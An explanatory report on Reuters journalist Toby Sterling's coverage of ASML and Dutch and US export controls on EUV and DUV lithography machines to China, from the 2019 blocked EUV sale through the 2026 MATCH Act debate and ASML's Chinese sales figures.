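# Toby Sterling's Reuters reporting on ASML and the export of chipmaking machines to China

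## The reporter, the machines and the blocked EUV sale of 2018–2020

Toby Sterling reports for the news agency Reuters from Amsterdam. He covers general news from the Netherlands and Belgium, such as *Mink found to have coronavirus on two Dutch farms* and the acquittal of a Dutch doctor in a euthanasia case. He also covers ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing computer chips, and the rules on what it may sell to China. He shared the byline on a Reuters investigation of that subject in January 2020 and was still writing about it in July 2026, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

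ASML, based in Veldhoven in the south of the Netherlands, is the only company that sells machines for printing the most advanced chips, including those used to train and run large AI models. The United States wants to keep these machines out of China, but it could not simply forbid their sale because they are Dutch products. It first tested what else it could do when ASML planned to ship a single machine to a Chinese customer in 2019.

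### Lithography, EUV and DUV

A chip consists of many patterned layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography prints the patterns. The machine uses light to project a reduced image of a mask, a plate with the design of one layer, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The factory develops the coating, etches the pattern into the material beneath, and repeats the process for the next layer.

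How fine a line one exposure can print depends mainly on the wavelength of the light. Engineers estimate the smallest feature as

k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) expresses how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. They shine it through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35, and the industry calls them immersion machines for that reason. With a k₁ of 0.27 the formula gives a little under 39 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a much smaller aperture of 0.33 and a more relaxed k₁ of 0.32, they reach about 13.

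An EUV machine produces light of that wavelength by using a laser to turn droplets of tin into plasma. Glass and air both absorb this light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Each mirror absorbs roughly 30% of the light that reaches it, leaving only about 2% for the wafer after eleven reflections. The Japanese manufacturers Canon and Nikon gave up on the technology. ASML spent around €10 billion on it, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), an article on the trade site Optics.org, and the company says the know-how is virtually impossible to copy.

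A chipmaker without EUV can still use an immersion machine to print finer lines than the machine can print in one exposure. It splits a layer's pattern into two or more coarser patterns and prints them one after another, so that the lines of the second fall into the gaps of the first. Chipmakers call this multipatterning. It takes more machine time, and it lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because each extra pass has to line up with the earlier ones and can introduce defects.

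Sterling (2024) reported in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made advanced chips this way. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told an event in New York that month that Chinese firms would reach the 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometre levels with DUV machines. These figures are names for generations of chips and no longer measure anything on them. He added that yields would get worse at each step, until the result was a feat of engineering that made no economic sense. Fouquet was talking about profit, but a government that wants a limited number of chips for strategic reasons can choose to pay for the spoiled ones too. The lack of EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips expensive to produce in China, but not impossible.

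### One supplier and the control of AI chips

Compute governance means influencing who can develop powerful AI by controlling the chips it needs or the machines that make them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that a government can count and deny to a buyer. A large training run is also difficult to hide, since it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.

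ASML comes into the argument because so few companies can make such chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the American designer Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the 10 nanometre level and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on EUV machines, which only ASML makes. A second supplier could not appear quickly, because EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

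Officials can also track EUV machines one by one because there are so few of them, whereas chips are far smaller and more numerous. ASML sold 26 of the machines in 2019. A factory that runs around the clock and uses EUV for ten layers of each wafer needs about ten of them to produce 135,000 wafers a month.

Sastry and colleagues mentioned in a footnote the view that substitutes for EUV could produce high-end chips, but with a significant loss of efficiency. They also warned that compute governance gives its targets a reason to evade the controls and build their own supply chain. They did not prescribe a particular policy, and they disagreed among themselves about which would be desirable.

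*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, raises a more technical difficulty. It counts restrictions on chipmaking equipment among the things governments can already do. But export controls depend on abilities they do not themselves provide: checking who uses a product after the sale and for what, noticing when it travels on through a third country, and preventing a barred customer from renting the same computing power in the cloud or combining many weaker chips to the same effect.

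How much this matters for lithography depends on the assumption. An EUV machine weighs 180 tons and is roughly the size of a school bus, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, a June 2026 Reuters report by Shah, Dey and Peverieri. That makes it much harder to pass through a middleman than a crate of processors. Rules on lithography machines do not cover renting, so a Chinese company that cannot buy good chips from a domestic factory may still use foreign ones over the internet. Ansari also observed that export controls would give less leverage if advanced manufacturing spread to more companies and countries.

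### The licence of 2018 and the American campaign

The Nikkei Asian Review was the first to report trouble with the Chinese order, on 6 November 2019, in *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire*. Its sources named the customer as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but ASML has never confirmed this. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the story, *China Chip Production Hits Road Bump With EUV Shipment Delayed*, SMIC was to receive the machine by the end of 2019 and finish installing it by the middle of 2020. One of Nikkei's sources said that ASML was holding the machine back to avoid upsetting the US government. ASML denied this, and a spokeswoman said that the company had applied for a licence and wanted to serve customers all over the world, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*.

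Two months later, on 6 January 2020, Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020) published *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. They credited Nikkei with the news of the delay and revealed the American government's campaign behind it. Alexandra Alper worked on the story in Washington, Sterling in Amsterdam and Stephen Nellis in San Francisco.

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML needed the licence because EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. China is not a member. The arrangement lets the exporting country decide on each licence, so it gave the United States no veto.

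American officials looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. Under American rules, a high-tech product made abroad often needed a US licence for export to China if more than 25% of its value came from American components, a threshold lawyers call the de minimis rule. For a $150 million machine, that meant more than $37.5 million in US components. The US Department of Commerce audited the EUV machine and found that it did not reach the threshold, which is consistent with the great majority of its parts coming from Europe. By the time the story appeared, the department was considering a lower threshold for some cases. Sterling later reported that in 2023 Washington claimed control over two DUV models, arguing that they contained some US parts.

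The United States could then only try to persuade the Dutch. Officials of the two countries held at least four rounds of talks, and American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks. Meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and in January 2019. In June Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, visited the Netherlands and urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. Pompeo was vaguer in public, telling reporters in The Hague on 3 June that allies should not "do anything that would endanger our shared security interest", without mentioning chip machines.

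Rutte went to the White House on 18 July. Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with Dutch officials during the visit, and the Americans gave Rutte a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology. Reuters could not establish whether President Trump raised the sale with Rutte.

Most of this account comes from people whom Reuters did not name, and the number of them varies from claim to claim.

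| Claim | Basis in the Reuters report |
|---|---|
| The Netherlands licensed the sale in 2018 | Two anonymous sources |
| The governments held at least four rounds of talks | Three anonymous sources |
| The Commerce Department audited the machine | Two anonymous sources |
| US parts fell below the 25% threshold | One of those two |
| Pompeo urged Rutte to block the sale | Three anonymous sources |
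| Kupperman raised the sale on 18 July, and Rutte received the intelligence report | One former US official |
| The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and no new one followed in the next eight weeks | Public licence database of the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

The database also supports the two people who spoke of a licence, because a licence must be granted before it can expire. Only one person described the result of the audit, but American behaviour is broadly consistent with that account, since officials with the legal power to block the sale would have had little need for the secretary of state to plead with Rutte. The account of the intelligence report has less support. Kupperman did not reply to Reuters, and the White House and Rutte's office declined to comment.

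### The responses of January 2020

Within two weeks, the American and Chinese ambassadors in The Hague had both spoken about the case to the leading Dutch financial daily. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reported their remarks in English. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, openly confirmed the lobbying. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," he said, adding that such sensitive technology "does not belong in certain places". The Chinese ambassador, Xu Hong, had told the paper earlier that week that he was concerned that the Netherlands was letting the trade relationship become political, and that relations between the two countries would suffer if this continued.

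The Dutch government made only general statements. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Irene Gerritsen, had told Reuters that the Netherlands has sovereign discretion over such licences. She now said that the government weighs economic and security interests, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020). Het Financieele Dagblad reported that almost every party in parliament agreed that the decision was for the Netherlands alone. Arne Weverling, a member for Rutte's party, the VVD, said the minister did not need ambassadors to make it.

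When ASML presented its 2019 results on 22 January, Peter Wennink, its chief executive at the time, told the press he was surprised at how long the renewal was taking. *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* recorded that he expected the delay to have "zero impact" on ASML's finances. If ASML could not ship to country A, he said, it would ship to country B, C or D. The figures support him for the short term. ASML expected to ship 35 EUV machines in 2020 for about €4.5 billion, so the Chinese order was less than 3% of one year's output, and the company had taken €6.2 billion of new EUV orders in 2019. The longer-term stakes were larger because, according to DutchNews.nl, ASML was counting on billions of euros of sales in China through EUV technology. Finding another customer for one machine would not make up for losing that whole market.

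### Whether the pressure worked

Reuters concluded that the American pressure "appears to have worked", then stated more firmly that shortly after the White House visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence. Reuters cited no source for that second claim, and the dates and documents support a slightly different account.

The licence expired on 30 June 2019, eighteen days before Rutte went to the White House, so his visit cannot explain the expiry. American pressure is also not needed to explain why ASML had not used the licence. If SMIC was due to receive the machine at the end of the year, ASML may have had nothing ready to ship by June.

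The visit could have affected the renewal. The foreign ministry would normally consider a request within eight weeks, a period that ran from 30 June to 25 August, and Rutte's meeting in Washington fell in the third week. The database shows that the ministry did not issue a new licence in the remaining weeks. But it does not record reasons, so it cannot show whether the ministry had refused a request or was still considering it.

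Evidence from January 2020 suggests that the Dutch government delayed its decision rather than refusing a licence. ASML told Reuters that it was still waiting for approval of a new request. Nearly two weeks later, DutchNews.nl reported that the foreign ministry was still dealing with the request, and WorldECR reported that ASML was still waiting on 23 January. No one could document that the government had "decided not to renew" the licence. It left the application unanswered well past the usual period, which kept the machine out of China as a refusal would have, and may have given less offence in Beijing.

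The best evidence that the Americans stopped the sale is that Rutte's government granted a licence in 2018 but failed to grant one in 2019 for what was, as far as anyone has reported, the same sale. The large known difference between the two years is the campaign that Alper and her colleagues described, and Hoekstra's remarks confirm that it took place. How it worked is less clear. Rutte's ministers may have given way to an ally against their own judgement, or they may have read the American intelligence and come to share the worry. Nikkei's source suggested that ASML held back of its own accord, but the company denied this, and Wennink's complaint about the wait makes it less likely. American pressure remains the most probable reason that no licence came. The White House visit was part of that pressure, but nothing on record shows that this was when the Dutch changed their minds.

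Later statements add little to the evidence. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, praised the first Trump administration for "successfully pressing the Netherlands" over EUV, in a letter that the committee published as *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). But he was asking for more pressure on the Dutch, and an earlier success helped his case. The letter is more useful as a sign of how the reasons for the policy have shifted. Moolenaar called lithography exports "crucial to winning the AI and broader technology competition with China". The Reuters story of January 2020 did not mention AI. It referred to fast microprocessors for consumer electronics and military use, and Optics.org wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Washington feared military applications or wanted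 to slow China's progress in fields such as 5G.

The Dutch government has not granted an EUV licence for China since. Sterling wrote in 2024 that the government, under US pressure, "has never allowed" ASML to ship its best EUV machines to Chinese customers. That is accurate about the outcome but omits the months in 2018 and 2019 when ASML had permission to ship one. ASML (2024) confirmed that September that sales of its EUV machines still required a licence. In June 2026, after a news report that American officials suspected one had reached China, the company told Shah and colleagues that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, nor any component specially designed for one.

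## Dutch and US licence rules for DUV machines since 2023

While the Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China, ASML could still sell its immersion DUV machines there. Chinese chipmakers used them for multipatterning, and American officials turned their attention to these machines next. The US Commerce Department had already issued broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022, and it updated them every year until December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* As in 2019, the department could restrict machines built in Veldhoven either by persuading the Dutch to act or by finding its own legal claim over the machines, and in 2023 it did both.

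### The Dutch order of June 2023

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister at the time, announced the first controls on DUV machines in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. She gave national security as the reason and did not name China or ASML. The government published the order on 30 June. From 1 September, ASML needed a Dutch export licence to ship the NXT:2000i, or any later immersion model, outside the European Union.

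The Dutch order covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another. The government could not separate ASML's older and newer immersion models by how fine a pattern they print in one exposure, because they use the same wavelength and aperture. Overlay is especially important in multipatterning, so the order covered the machines best suited to that technique. A chipmaker could still attempt multipatterning on the older models, at a lower yield.

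Sales continued after 1 September. The Dutch government went on granting licences for shipments until the end of the year, while ASML warned its Chinese customers not to expect the machines from January 2024, as Sterling later wrote. Chinese chipmakers therefore had ten months between the announcement and the expected cut-off to buy ahead.

### The American claim on two older models

On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department published a rule covering the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, models just less advanced than those covered by the Dutch rules. According to Sterling, the legal argument was that the machines contained some US parts. The same argument had failed for the EUV machine because its US content was below the 25% threshold.

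This time the department changed the threshold for US content. Section 734.4(a)(3) of the US Export Administration Regulations sets no minimum share for lithography machines of this class if the buyer will use them to develop or produce advanced chips, so one American component is enough to make a Dutch machine subject to a US licence. ASML could not easily avoid American components, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for DUV machines in San Diego.

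The zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own export control list. The Dutch government could therefore end the American claim over the 1970i and 1980i, but only by controlling their export itself.

The rule also covered only some sales of the two models to China. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued after the company had asked the US government for clarification, described the restrictions as applying to a "limited number of advanced production facilities". A Chinese factory making simple chips for cars or household appliances could presumably still order a 1980i. Unlike the Dutch order, which depended only on the model and whether it left the European Union, the US rule therefore depended on what the customer did with the machine.

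Sterling reported that ASML struggled to keep up with the two sets of requirements. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American move meant for the country's sovereignty. Even a member who did not favour sales to China could be troubled by it, because the Dutch government had decided only months earlier which machines needed a licence, and the Americans had extended the list without its agreement.

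### The licence revoked at the end of 2023

ASML announced on 1 January 2024 that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines during the rest of 2023, which affected a small number of customers in China. Sterling (2024), in *ASML shares dip after Netherlands revokes licence for some China exports*, reported the following day that it was unclear how many machines were involved.

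The revocation probably stopped only a few machines. The licence covered shipments in 2023, and customers already expected to receive nothing from 1 January 2024, so only machines due to ship in the last weeks of the year could be affected. Sterling put their price at tens of millions of euros each. ASML had forecast sales of €6.7 billion to €7.1 billion for the quarter, a range wide enough to cover the loss of several machines. The company expected no material effect on its results, and its shares fell by 0.7%.

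The Dutch foreign ministry did not explain the decision, and a spokesperson told Reuters only that it reviewed licence requests case by case. The Chinese foreign ministry protested and called on the Netherlands to respect the law and the stability of both countries' markets. The Dutch government had gone further than in 2019, when it left a request unanswered, by cancelling permission that ASML still held. Chinese buyers could therefore no longer assume that a licence guaranteed delivery.

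### Licensing returns to The Hague

On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, who had become trade minister that summer, announced that the 1970i and 1980i would need a Dutch export licence. "I'm making this decision for our safety," she said, adding that technological developments had increased the security risks of exporting these machines. Although the Dutch requirement was new, Sterling rightly described it as the Dutch government "effectively retaking oversight" from the United States. Under an exception in the American regulation, the zero threshold stopped applying to the two models once the Netherlands had listed them, and the ordinary 25% threshold applied instead. The machines presumably contained less American content than that, since the Commerce Department would otherwise hardly have needed a special rule.

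The details of the announcement fit this reading. ASML expected no effect on its earnings that year or later, which makes sense if the same machines merely needed a licence from a different government. The US Commerce Department had updated its export rules the day before, and the Dutch copied the American wording on lithography. Identical wording was useful because any machine covered by the American definition but not the Dutch one would have stayed under US control.

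Sterling called the decision a practical move that should ease some of the tension between the two governments. The decision only partly resolved the complaint about sovereignty. Dutch officials could again decide on each application, and could in principle approve a sale that Washington would have refused. But they had regained that power by adopting the American list, and the Commerce Department, which had brought Dutch machines under US licence rules by rewriting a regulation, could do so again for another model.

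### Servicing as a lever

A licence rule for new machines has little effect on those already in Chinese factories. These machines need regular maintenance to stay accurate enough for production, because parts wear out and optics drift. ASML supplies the replacement parts, the software updates and many of the engineers. A government that restricts servicing can therefore reduce what a chipmaker gets from machines it already owns, including any it bought to get ahead of a deadline.

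*New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how heavily China's two main memory-chip makers rely on ASML equipment. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory that computers use while running, and YMTC makes flash memory for storage. CSIS expects that an abrupt end to deliveries or servicing would reduce their production capacity. In its view, this would also hurt the United States, because memory is already scarce and lower Chinese output would raise prices for consumer electronics and for the American companies that run large data centres.

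US rules issued in October 2022 barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there, but its Dutch and Chinese engineers could continue. In April 2024 Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, travelled to the Netherlands to ask for limits on those engineers' work.

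The Dutch government responded cautiously. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that it planned not to renew some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China when they expired at the end of the year. Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said when asked about this that the government would also consider ASML's economic interests. The government did not end servicing and parts supply altogether, whatever it did with individual licences, and American legislators were still trying to restrict them two years later.

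### What the MATCH Act would change

By then Congress had taken the lead from the Commerce Department on export controls. The department had not substantially changed the controls on chipmaking equipment under the second Trump administration, and ChinaTalk noted that the administration had even considered loosening some chip controls. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and the Senate.

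A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), dated 27 March, would have American officials press allied governments to adopt countrywide controls on certain chipmaking equipment, or rules with the same practical effect. For ASML, these would cover sales of immersion DUV machines, both old and new models, to any customer in China. The draft sets stricter rules for a list of Chinese facilities. Allies would have to require licences for sending any applicable item to those facilities and for servicing such items there. These licences would be subject to a "licensing policy of denial", which means that companies could apply but officials would be instructed to refuse.

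Rallies' *Draft MATCH Act Would Block ASML’s Immersion DUV Sales*, a summary for investors, lists five target companies: the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the electronics group Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

The bill would give allies 150 days to comply. If the Netherlands or Japan did not match the American restrictions by then, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their companies' equipment, according to an announcement by the bill's Senate sponsors cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The bill resembles the October 2023 rule, which also let the Dutch avoid American licensing by imposing the control themselves. That rule covered two models at a few advanced factories and set no deadline, and the Dutch took almost eleven months to act on it. The bill would cover much more equipment, allow less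 than half that time, and leave the Commerce Department no discretion to wait.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July the bill's supporters were trying to attach it, along with two bills on AI chips, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a measure attached to it does not need a separate vote.

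Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his consent to the measures on 3 December 2026. He was the last legislator whose consent the supporters needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, said this was the first time he had signalled support for them. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills, and that the full defence package could appear within days. The package still had to pass both chambers.

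Negotiators had meanwhile softened the part on servicing. According to Faisal, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas earlier versions would have banned the work outright. How much that helps ASML depends on how officials are told to handle the requests. A rule that they refuse nearly all of them, as in the March draft, would be close to a ban. If officials can judge each request, Chinese factories may keep running on terms that the United States can tighten or relax.

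### The case for a countrywide rule and the Dutch objection

The bill's supporters begin their argument with the importance of AI. On 22 April, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, offered a substitute text to the committee in the U.S. House of Representatives. The text begins by stating that advanced computing such as AI is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power", then states that the United States and its allies have an advantage in the equipment needed to make advanced chips.

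The argument for a countrywide rule is that rules that depend on the customer are hard to enforce. Under the American rule of 2023, an exporter had to know what a factory would produce. But a 1980i can be used in a factory for simple chips or one for advanced chips, and its owner may later make different chips with it or move it. Officials in The Hague or Washington would have to detect such changes from abroad. Under a countrywide rule, they only need to know that the machine is going to China, which is easy to establish for equipment of this size. Ansari's survey found that export controls need checks on how equipment is used after the sale but do not provide them, and a countrywide rule makes many of those checks unnecessary.

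The bill would also stop sales that pose little danger. Most chips are not AI chips, and a factory that makes controllers for washing machines would lose access to immersion machines just as SMIC would. Whether this is a fault depends on how likely such a factory is to pass its machines on or start making advanced chips itself. Supporters consider that risk serious enough to justify the lost sales. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, disputes the risk, at least for Europe. He said that the EU and its members had effective controls and that there was "no leakage", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on Politico's coverage. Neither his statement nor the text of the bill shows how often Chinese factories divert machines to advanced production.

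The Dutch government objects first to the bill's reach. Its foreign ministry told Politico in November that each country sets its own export rules, and that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reported. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma had already lobbied against the bill in Washington in June. His trip was the second by Dutch ministers over the bill in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

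On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also said the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). That is a worst case, because the March draft reserves its broadest restrictions for listed facilities, and ASML might still sell older, non-immersion machines to other Chinese customers. But the fear of losing the Chinese business explains why the Dutch cannot simply repeat their 2024 solution. Taking over the licences for the 1970i and 1980i cost ASML nothing, because the Americans had already restricted those machines. To match the MATCH Act's restrictions in time, the Dutch government would itself have to impose large new losses on ASML, and the company would be no better off than if the Americans had imposed them.

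Dutch decisions since 2023 slightly weaken the objection of principle. The Netherlands restricted the newer immersion machines, revoked part of a licence and adopted American wording for the older models, each time moving in the direction Washington wanted. It has defended its right to decide more firmly than it has defended any particular sale. Šefčovič took a similar position when he said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination with the United States on an equal footing.

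At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill, and several ministers raised it with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who took part by video. Germany has its own industry to protect, since two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make ASML's optics and lasers. On 2 December Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, appeared with President Emmanuel Macron in Paris and called the restrictions "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026).

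With the defence bill almost ready, Dutch members of parliament also wrote directly to the American legislators who would vote on it. They argued that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). In 2023 Dutch members had put their questions about American control to their own government. On 5 December The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal to Congress as well.

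## ASML's sales to China and what its leaders say about the controls

The Chinese business Jetten was defending had grown while the controls tightened. China had usually been ASML's third-largest market, behind Taiwan and South Korea. It became the largest in the third quarter of 2023, with 46% of sales, according to Reuters' *ASML shares dip after Netherlands pulls licence for some China exports* (2024), which Sterling reported with three colleagues. The share fell to 39% in the fourth quarter. *Sales to China support ASML's first-quarter earnings despite weak bookings* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2024) reported a record 49% for the first quarter of 2024. By then, Chinese customers could no longer expect to get the newer immersion machines.

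China's share of ASML's sales was 33% in 2025. It was 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). ASML expects about 20% for all of 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

These percentages are not all shares of the same total. ASML earns money from selling machines, which it reports as net system sales, and from servicing machines its customers already own. Its quarterly breakdown by country covers only net system sales, but news reports often shorten the term to "sales".

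| Period | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% | Probably net system sales |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 39% | Net system sales |
| All of 2023 | 29% | Probably net system sales |
| First quarter of 2024 | 49% | Net system sales |
| All of 2025 | 33% | Probably net system sales |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | Net system sales |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | Net system sales |
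| All of 2026 (forecast) | About 20% | All revenue, according to Zhang |

### How the share rose while sales fell

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 39% in the last quarter of 2023 to a record 49% in the next quarter, but the value of its purchases fell from about €2.2 billion to about €1.9 billion. ASML (2024) reported revenue of €7,237 million for the first of these quarters, including €1,555 million from servicing, which leaves €5,682 million for machines. In the second, revenue was €5,290 million, including €1,324 million from servicing, which leaves €3,966 million for machines. The Taipei Times (2024) gave the same two amounts for China. They confirm that the percentages are shares of machine sales, since 39% of all revenue would have been €2.8 billion.

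Sales of machines to China therefore fell by about 12% between the two quarters, while sales to the rest of the world fell by about 42%, from €3.5 billion to €2.0 billion. If customers elsewhere had bought as much as before, China's share would have dropped to 36%. Bloomberg's *China Is Still ASML’s Top Market Despite US Chip Equipment Curbs* (2024) reports that Taiwan's share more than halved and the American share fell to 6% because large chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung were waiting out a slump in phones and computers. Bloomberg called the Chinese sales "resilient", which describes them better than the record percentage does.

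In 2026, by contrast, China's share shrank largely because ASML was selling so much elsewhere. The company expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. China's share, a fifth of that, would be about €9 billion. In 2023, when revenue was €27.6 billion, its 29% share was worth €8 billion at most. If both percentages cover only machines, and the one quarter for which servicing revenue is known is typical of each year, sales to China come to a little over €6 billion in both years. On either reading, ASML expects to sell China at least as much in 2026 as it did in 2023. It also expects its EUV business to grow by more than 45% in 2026, which lowers China's share because no EUV machine can go there.

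Single quarters are a poor guide to ASML's sales to China. Rochefort (2026) reported in *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %*, on the French technology site Clubic, that these sales rose by 109% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. But the second quarter had been unusually weak, and ASML's total revenue also grew by about 25%. If machine sales grew at the same pace as total revenue, China's share of them rose from 14% to roughly 23%, less than half of its record share.

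### Why Chinese customers bought so much

The controls caused some of the buying. In an updated version of their April report, Sterling and Vifflin (2024) attributed the 29% share for 2023 partly to customers who bought mid-range machines before the restrictions took full effect on 1 January 2024. But stockpiling of the restricted models cannot explain the €1.9 billion of the following quarter, when Chinese buyers could no longer buy them. Some customers may have continued by stockpiling older models because they feared the next rule would cover those too.

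Late deliveries may also account for part of the surge. ASML takes orders long before it ships machines. In the last quarter of 2023, it took €9.2 billion in new orders and sold €5.7 billion of machines. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, chipmakers wanted more machines than ASML could build. When customers in Taiwan and the United States later postponed purchases, ASML could use the free capacity to fill old Chinese orders. This would explain why deliveries to China held up as others fell. It explains less of China's 33% share in 2025, because ASML should have worked through orders from the shortage by then.

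Chinese chipmakers also wanted machines that the rules did not cover. Sterling and Vifflin reported that they were "flocking" to older ASML equipment, which they use to make chips for refrigerators, cars, toys and smartphones. The industry group SEMI forecast that China would add more chipmaking capacity in 2024 than any other country. Fouquet also said much of the Chinese business was in mature chip technology, according to Bloomberg's *ASML CEO sees US pressure building for more China semiconductor restrictions*.

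ASML's own forecast is the best evidence for this explanation. The company estimated that the export rules would reduce its sales of DUV machines to China by 10% to 15% in 2024, and Bloomberg reported the upper figure. If that was right, the rules did not cover at least 85% of those sales. ASML had a reason to reassure its investors, but a much larger loss would have appeared in its results within months, and sales to China stayed high. The forecast does not prove that all these machines went to harmless factories, since the uncontrolled immersion models can also be used for multipatterning.

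Ordinary demand for older machines was therefore probably the largest cause, with stockpiling adding to it in 2023 and late deliveries affecting the timing. Separating the three would require the model, order date and date of first use of each machine. A stockpiled machine would typically be a restricted model that the customer ordered after the Dutch announcement of March 2023, received before January 2024 and perhaps left in storage. A late delivery would have an order date in 2021 or 2022. A machine bought to make simple chips would be an older model that went into production soon after it arrived. ASML's quarterly results give the number of machines sold and each country's share of their value, but they do not show which models each country bought or when it ordered them.

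Later sales are a rougher test, because customers who have stockpiled should buy less afterwards. That did not happen in early 2024, and Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told investors in April that he expected strong Chinese demand for the rest of the year. Fouquet did not warn of a "significant" drop until October 2025, when he said he expected one in 2026 (Le Monde, 2025). The 14% share in the second quarter of 2026 fits his warning, but the doubling of sales in the next quarter does not. By then the MATCH Act had been before Congress for months, and Chinese chipmakers again had a reason to buy early. Fouquet gave a different reason on the October earnings call, saying that domestic investment was paying for new chip factories in China, which he expected to support demand in 2027 and beyond. Order dates would also help to show which reason explains the rise.

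### What Wennink, Fouquet and Dassen have said

ASML's leaders have argued since at least 2023 that the controls encourage the competition they are meant to prevent. Wennink told Bloomberg that year that the more pressure the Chinese came under, "the more likely it is that they will double up their efforts". He was more careful while the two governments were still negotiating. On an investor call in April 2024, he said only that they were discussing American demands for an end to servicing and that ASML was giving them information.

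He retired that month and became blunter. In July 2024 he told a Dutch radio programme that "ideology" was driving the conflict over chips, according to Fortune (2024). He also described his former job as a balancing act in which he lobbied Western governments against tight restrictions to protect ASML's sales and complained to senior Chinese politicians to protect its intellectual property. He said officials in Washington had come to regard him as a "friend" of China.

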